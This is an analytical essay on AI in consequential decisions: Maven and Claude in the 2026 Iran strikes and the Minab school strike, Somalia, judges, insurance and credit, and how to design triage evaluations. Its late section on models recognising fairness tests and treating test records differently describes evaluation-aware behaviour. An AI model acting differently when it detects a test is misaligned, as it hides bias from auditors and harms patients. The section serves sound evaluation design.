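Maven's language features have run on Anthropic's Claude under a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Reports disagree about what Claude did in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists as damage reports came in. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*,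 that Claude did not draw up target lists.

Some of this may be a disagreement about words. If other software chose the sites and Claude summarised the intelligence on each, one reporter could say Claude helped to produce the list and another could say it did not. Either way, an officer who had one minute to review each site would depend heavily on the summary.

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision had been followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know whether the principle had been followed without knowing how the models were used. The objection is fair if he was vouching for a particular strike.

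Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover a system in which an officer approves every target, however quickly.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Much earlier, the research group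 Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. Of the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks.

The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post satellite analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American target records still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility in 2026.

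One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and US government auditors had criticised the system in 2020.

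In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, citing people involved in it. According to the EconoTimes summary, Maven included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

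*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is from a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than its text. It cites a Bloomberg report that some staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. That would be an omission error, like a clinician's failure to act when no alert appears.

The newsletter reports that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm, whose job was to look for such mistakes, by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the Minab site before the strike. It is still unclear whether anyone requested the optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

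### People, software or both

In March, six months before Bloomberg's report, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the new walls and entrances, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. If they were right, AI might well have prevented the disaster, since a program could have searched the internet for every site on the list. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

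Klare reports that officials likewise told the New York Times the cause was probably "human error in wartime". Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, so armed forces evidently make such mistakes without a language model.

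According to the overreliance explanation, the record was wrong, and haste and misplaced trust removed the last chance to notice the error. Palantir denies any responsibility. It told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

Software is partly to blame only if people would have done better without it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Human reviewers had already looked at the building several times and left its entry unchanged, so a slower review might have failed too. But CSIS estimates that the military struck ten times as many targets in a day, 1,000, as it could have before Maven. A shorter list might have left out the school or given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

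CNN's reporting complicates the account that staff trusted software that gave them no warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, the software did issue warnings, at least about the age of the data. Both accounts could be accurate if the alerts appeared at one stage and the staff who trusted Maven worked at another, but only the full inquiry could establish that.

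The file described a Guard Corps facility, so in these accounts no person or model weighed the pupils' lives against a military gain. A model with excellent moral judgement would probably have approved the same file unless it checked how old the information was. The moral decision that mattered came earlier, when commanders decided how much to check a target before attacking it. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew then that the data were old.

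No public evidence shows whether Claude processed anything about the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October. Cohen reports that by early July it had not ordered a standard review of all the relevant intelligence. One American official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

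Databases of AI incidents can lose these distinctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects such incidents from news reports. Its entry on the campaign, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, states that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on civilians. The entry dates from April, when reporters knew much less about how the site had got onto the target list. Someone who counted such entries would record one AI-caused disaster that someone relying on Albergotti's sources would leave out.

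Maven's wide use also makes it hard to tell whether the system made mistaken strikes more common. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Any mistaken strike would therefore very likely have involved Maven even if it did not raise the error rate, and there were hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

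### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on a school in Iran, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether civilians use a building. Staff use more public information about civilian activity, and must do more to update information about planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

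These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. A program that compared each entry with recent images and business listings might well have caught the school. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so an error an analyst finds can remain there, as it did in 2019. A second software check may also encourage the trust that Bloomberg's sources described, especially if officers assume that an unflagged site is safe. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

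### Early Maven in Somalia

Maven's use in Somalia offers a longer record, though of image recognition rather than generative AI. The Pentagon introduced the software there in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, in partnership with The Intercept.

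Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives figures for alleged American strikes in the two years on either side of that date. The last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

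Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed, and says the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that AI's effect is almost impossible to isolate.

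Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. Advocates had promised greater accuracy, and a large improvement should have been visible unless the new rules hid it. In older Pentagon figures, which Air Force Times takes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather.

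Shabibi also describes a case in which the software worked as designed and civilians may have died as a result. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the American team had missed, but the ground commander had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. The commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

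### Surveys of American judges

A survey can reach people whose use of AI never caused an incident. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* describes the first such survey to use a random sample of American federal judges. The researchers selected 502 judges from four kinds of court and received 112 replies in December 2025, a response rate of 22 per cent.

More than 60 per cent of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30 per cent) and document review (15.5 per cent). Judges were more likely to use products made for lawyers than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. One in three allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, while about a fifth formally prohibited it. Nearly half said their court's administration offered no training.

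Even a randomly selected sample can mislead if many of the people selected do not reply. About 69 of the 112 judges who replied had used AI. If none of the 390 who did not reply had used it, the true figure for the sample would be 14 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make 60 per cent too high. Others may have preferred not to admit using it, which would make it too low.

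The figures also combine judges who looked up one statute with a legal search tool last year and judges who have a chatbot draft rulings every day. Most of the American judges, like Pakistan's trial judges, seem to want help with the law more than a verdict. A tool that overlooks a precedent could still influence their rulings.

Two federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained errors. In letters that the Senate released in October 2025, they explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity on one draft and an intern had used ChatGPT on the other, and that both drafts went out before the usual checks. The letters don't show how often this happens in federal courts. These errors came to light because lawyers in the cases spotted false statements, and a one-sided summary with no false statement in it would be much harder to spot.

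### Denied insurance claims

The best-known American disputes over automated insurance decisions involve older kinds of software. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care while his doctors thought he still needed it. The families say the company relied on nH Predict, which is not a generative model. It estimates how long a patient's recovery should take by comparing the patient with past patients.

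UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps carers and families plan for what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and on the terms of the patient's plan. But the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's prediction. Employees working to such a target would have little freedom to disagree with the tool, whoever formally made the decision.

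In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue two, for breach of contract and bad faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling meant that the allegations, if true, could amount to a broken promise, but the judge did not decide whether they were true.

According to the complaint over nH Predict, more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Coverage of the case often reported the first figure as the tool's error rate. If the insurer issued 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win about 180, and nobody would learn whether the other 99,800 were right. The overall error rate could be anything from under 1 per cent to nearly 100. People with strong cases are probably more likely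 to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high for denials in general, but many very ill patients with strong cases never appeal.

In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee with access to company records reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. As in Somalia, the timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause, because the company could have both refused more requests and bought software in order to cut spending.

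Cigna, another large insurer, used a simpler system called PxDx. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that it compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of approved tests and procedures, and passed the mismatches to company doctors for rejection. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna answered that the system contained no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the system never kept patients from receiving care because it ran only after treatment, but a rejected claim could still leave the patient with the bill.

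If those figures are right, a doctor's formal approval protected patients very little, and it took no advanced technology to make that approval meaningless. A language model could improve on PxDx by reading the whole medical record instead of two codes. But it could also write a fluent, personal explanation for each refusal, which would make a one-second review look careful to the patient and to any regulator who sampled the letters.

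### Refused loans and low credit limits

The dispute over wives' credit limits on the Apple Card ended in favour of the bank, Goldman Sachs. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by sex. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because one was only an additional user on the other's card. The regulator criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The couples had seen a real difference in treatment, but each couple could compare only two people, and testing whether sex discrimination explained the difference required the whole set of applications.

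That finding did not settle whether the criteria were fair in a wider sense. If married women have thinner credit histories because banks long treated husbands as the main borrower, a rule that rewards long histories will keep them at a disadvantage. The regulator's job was to enforce existing lending law, which permits lenders to use a person's credit record.

In a later case, by contrast, the student loan company Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts. She said that its underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. No court ruled on the allegations. A lender can argue that graduates of some colleges repay less often, so the figure helps to predict risk. The argument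 against using it is that it penalises a careful borrower for defaults by former students of the same college, and in the United States the choice of college is closely tied to race. Earnest used a scoring model, but Cook and Kazinnik found that Mistral's language model also inferred race from the name of a university.

Regulators could investigate Goldman Sachs and Earnest because each had a fixed set of inputs and a stored decision for every applicant. An investigator could compare similar people, or remove one input and recalculate. A language model that reads bank statements and emails leaves a less orderly record and may answer differently when rerun. American law also entitles refused applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. A lender using a simple scoring formula can work out which fields lowered the score. A language model can list reasons just as easily, but the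 list may leave out what drove the decision, as Claude 4 Sonnet's reasons did in the hiring tests. An applicant given such a list may spend a year paying down a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

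## What a revealing evaluation would test

A borrower cannot tell from a model's stated reasons what led it to refuse a loan. A researcher can test whether a fact affected the decision by changing only that fact in the file and seeing whether the answer changes. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, proposes moral tests built around such changes. *Nature* published it in February 2026.

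### Performance and competence

Most tests measure moral performance. Haas and her co-authors want to measure moral competence, or whether the right considerations produce a model's answers. One obstacle is the facsimile problem. Training data includes most published moral test questions and the experts' answers, so a good answer may be a copy. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, the researchers call for adversarial questions that are not in the training data and are written so that guessing the expected answer fails.

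*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of cases that could serve this purpose. An infertile man and his wife want a child, and the man's father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. A model that condemns both may be reacting to a resemblance to incest. A model that judges them differently could be responding to the deceit, the consent or the sex, so a stricter test would change one of these at a time.

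Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a single case, which the roadmap calls moral multidimensionality. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes asking the same question with many different details substituted in, some relevant and some not. Evaluators should vary the format too. Haas and her co-authors cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' judgements.

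To test how models handle moral pluralism, the fact that norms differ between cultures and fields, the roadmap suggests only an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. A related difficulty, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint to test. A hospital can check whether a model follows the local rule on how much a family may decide for an elderly patient, but no test of the model will show whether the rule is right.

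### Whether reliable answers are enough

Asking about competence might seem unnecessary if a model's answers are reliably good. A hospital can use a reliable blood analyser without asking whether it understands anaemia.

Haas and her co-authors reply that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The limits of performance testing support their claim. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 representative cases, a hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for patients like those tested. The result gives no assurance about a new disease, a revised protocol or a rare combination of illnesses, and the hospital cannot collect thousands of examples of each in advance. Evidence that a model responds to breathing difficulty and ignores the patient's address gives some reason to expect sensible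 answers in those cases too.

The objection still has force where a task is narrow and mistakes show up quickly. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because outsiders mostly have to infer competence from answers. In practice, testing competence means testing performance on deliberately varied cases.

### Reasonable answers instead of set answers

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to the answer keys. Of the 69 evaluations they surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that reasonable people disagree on hard moral questions, and that combining differing views into one key can produce verdicts that contradict each other.

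A revealing evaluation would test whether a model meets the standards that people in a diverse society expect of one another. The model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should be able to support them with adequate reasons. It should treat morally similar cases alike. Its errors should be understandable, so that others can predict them and take precautions. Someone still has to decide what range is acceptable, but that is less of a problem in triage than in most of ethics, because some triage mistakes are clear from the outcome, as when a patient stops breathing in the waiting room.

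They also object that almost every test gives the model a short, tidy story in which nearly every fact matters. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work and grading the model on the rest. Only one of the 69 evaluations gave models a raw stream of information. Three tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

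### Noticing what matters

The same research group then compared models with people. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models 12 published moral vignettes and asked them to list the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify what other information would be useful. Members of the public did the same, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

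A second experiment used 12 new cases with the important facts buried among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The researchers report these gaps on the scale developers use for reward scores. Converted to percentages, the gaps mean an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the human one about 41 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45 per cent and DeepSeek's 47 per cent. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and the philosophers did not differ significantly from the public.

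These gaps are modest, and the comparison favoured humans because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case. The second set of cases was also newer and messier than the first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clutter from the loss of memorised answers. Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay on the group's work, that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at identifying relevant features. The experiment with philosophers doesn't support that, since no model in it did significantly better than the public at this task.

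Newer models are less affected by irrelevant material. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then did so again with distracting stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were, with 1 for identical. Average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

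That is progress, though the standard is low for a hospital. A list can keep nine of ten features and still score well, even if the one it drops is the patient's drug allergy. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model giving the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable. And listing features is easier than acting on them, since distracting texts of the same kind did shift models' verdicts in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

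A dispute over another benchmark concerns this gap between knowing and using. In *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and leading models' analyses met only about 60 to 75 per cent of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write the criteria themselves. The criteria from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44 per cent of the original criteria too specific, and rewriting those raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

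The marking evidently caused some of the low marks. But GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being scored. Under the new criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, which suggests that the easier criteria no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points when writing criteria but only 54 per cent when analysing the cases, which is the ability a hospital would depend on. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

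### How averages hide instability

If a nurse sees patient A before B and B before C, she should see A before C. Mathematicians call this rule transitivity, and choices that break it cannot come from any ranking by urgency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested whether five models' moral choices follow this rule. The models repeatedly chose which of two wrongs was worse, such as an injury, a betrayal or an act of unfairness. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each of six levels of severity with the options in each order.

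In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, at least weakly. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, physical harm went from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to nearly the least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a clear ranking with physical harm at the top, much like most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Publishing only the averages would have made these three models appear to have stable values.

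The researchers read each choice from the first token of the answer, with extended reasoning switched off, so a model might do better if it could reason before answering. A consistent ranking would prove little on its own, since a model could rank patients alphabetically without contradicting itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes checking the structure of a model's judgements before asking whose values they match. In practice, a hospital could count a model's contradictions case by case.

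### An evaluation for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that reads the record of each patient arriving at the emergency department and marks the patient as urgent or able to wait. A nurse sees the mark and decides whether the patient can wait.

The test should use the hospital's own past records, with permission and with names replaced. The model is unlikely to have seen these in training. It should get each complete record, including the ambulance sheet, repeated entries and old clinic letters, so that it has to find the important line itself. The hospital also knows what happened to each patient, which is useful but imperfect evidence, because a patient may have stayed well only because someone treated her quickly.

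So people have to judge the records too. Five experienced triage nurses and emergency doctors could each rate the same 300 randomly chosen records without seeing the outcomes. At five minutes per rating, that takes 125 hours of staff time. Where at least four of the five agree, the evaluators compare the assistant's rating with theirs. Where the panel splits 3 to 2, either rating is acceptable, and the evaluators note whether the assistant flags the case as close. If it expresses equal confidence in split and unanimous cases, its answers leave out information the nurse needs.

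Next, the evaluators edit the records, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the record | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation is 88 per cent, not 97 | More urgent |
| A patient with a severe headache is 30 weeks pregnant | More urgent |
| The patient arrived on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No change |
| The name suggests a different race | No change |
| The patient's own words are in a different dialect | No change |
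| A patient with pneumonia is homeless | Same urgency, but perhaps a different plan for discharge |

The identity changes are a counterfactual audit, and should include stated traits, dialect and stigmatising notes as well as names. The clinical changes are needed because an assistant that marked everyone urgent would pass a test made only of identity changes. An assistant that reacted to every change would catch all the clinical ones, so the evaluators should report how often the assistant gets both kinds right on the same record. If it responds to 90 per cent of clinical changes and wrongly responds to 10 per cent of identity changes, and the errors are independent, it gets both right 81 per cent of the time. The clinical changes are best made to records near the line between urgent and non-urgent, because a patient who is already urgent cannot become more so.

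Lazar's group has tried a finer version of this in another setting, with ladders of seven statements that get steadily better or worse. Evaluators could build a triage ladder by lowering a patient's oxygen saturation from 97 to 94, 91 and 88 per cent. The assistant's urgency mark should never drop as the patient gets sicker. In other records, they could delete the blood pressure and see whether the assistant asks for it.

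Evaluators should run every version several times to tell random variation from prejudice. Lazar asks whether a model's real answer is a single response or the one it gives most often over many runs. For a hospital, the real answer is whichever one the software will show the nurse. If the product runs the model once, the evaluators should report how often single runs disagree, even if the majority answer is steady.

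In the last stage, the hospital randomly assigns nurses to work on the edited records with or without the assistant, and compares their final decisions. No nurse should see both versions of a record, since she would recognise the second, and this makes the stage much more expensive. Suppose nurses using the assistant mark 22 per cent of white patients urgent and 20 per cent of otherwise identical Black patients. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 6,500 decisions for each group of patients, and more once the analysis allows for each nurse's habits. A single hospital would probably have to settle for detecting larger gaps, or share the work with other hospitals.

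### How many pairs the audit needs

Testing the assistant alone takes far fewer cases, because each record serves as its own comparison. Let a be the share of pairs in which only the white version is marked urgent, and b the share in which only the Black version is. The number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap that does not exist. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, so an audit of this size would find a real gap four times out of five. If the true rates are 4 per cent and 2 per cent, then a + b is 0.06, a − b is 0.02, and n is about 1,175.

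An audit of that size should produce about 47 changes against Black patients and 23 or 24 in their favour. The other 1,100 or so pairs get the same mark twice and give no evidence of the direction of bias, so the audit needs many pairs. If the same rates held in a department that sees 10,000 Black patients a year, 400 would lose an urgent mark because of their race and 200 would gain one.

The total is sensitive to the assumptions:

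| Situation | Changes against | Changes in favour | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4% | 2% | 1,175 |
| Four identity comparisons, with a correction for multiple tests | 4% | 2% | 1,670 for each |
| Random variation adds 3 points each way | 7% | 5% | 2,350 |
| Net gap half as large | 3.5% | 2.5% | 4,700 |

Repeated runs reduce the random variation in the third row and can take less work than finding more records. But they cannot replace different patients, because running 100 records 12 times each gives 1,200 pairs that show only how the assistant treats those 100 people.

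The hospital should also decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate. Suppose the answer changed against the Black patient in 3 per cent of 1,175 pairs and in the Black patient's favour in another 3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1.4 points against Black patients to 1.4 points in their favour. That would rule out a gap of 2 points but not one of 1 point, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary.

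### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the assistant treats test records as it treats real ones. In the September 2026 audit of names, models usually recognised a fairness test when the files differed only in names, but rarely when they also differed in quality. Lazar mentions the same worry about plans to test whether models will help people evade illegitimate regimes.

Suppose the true rates are still 4 and 2 per cent, but the assistant recognises half of the test pairs and gives both versions in those pairs the same mark. The audit would then measure rates of 2 and 1 per cent. With 1,175 pairs, its chance of detecting any gap would fall from 80 per cent to about 50. Doubling the number of pairs would restore the original chance of detection, but the measured gap would still be half the true one. A model that recognises a test could also favour the group the audit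 appears designed to protect.

Whole records help because they look like ordinary work. The evaluators should submit the two versions of a record in separate sessions, mixed in with unedited records, and never mention bias. Afterwards, they can ask the assistant what a sample of the requests seemed to be for, and compare the gap between versions in pairs it recognised as a test with the gap in the other pairs. A model may not answer that question accurately, so the best check is a silent trial, in which the assistant marks real arrivals for a few weeks without the nurses seeing its marks. A silent trial has no paired identities, but if the assistant is much less accurate or consistent on live patients than on test records, the hospital has reason to distrust the test.

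### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with most credit scoring and tools that help judges apply the law. It exempts systems used only for military purposes. Suppliers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds fixed in advance before putting them on the market, and must examine the systems' data for likely bias. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A hospital should therefore check the text in force for the date that applies to its product.

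The United States has no equivalent general law. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that take federal money to begin making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that software classed as a medical device is safe and effective, but Congress has exempted some decision-support software whose basis a clinician can review independently. Neither the European Act nor the American rule requires anyone to pair identities, repeat runs or test the nurse and the software together.
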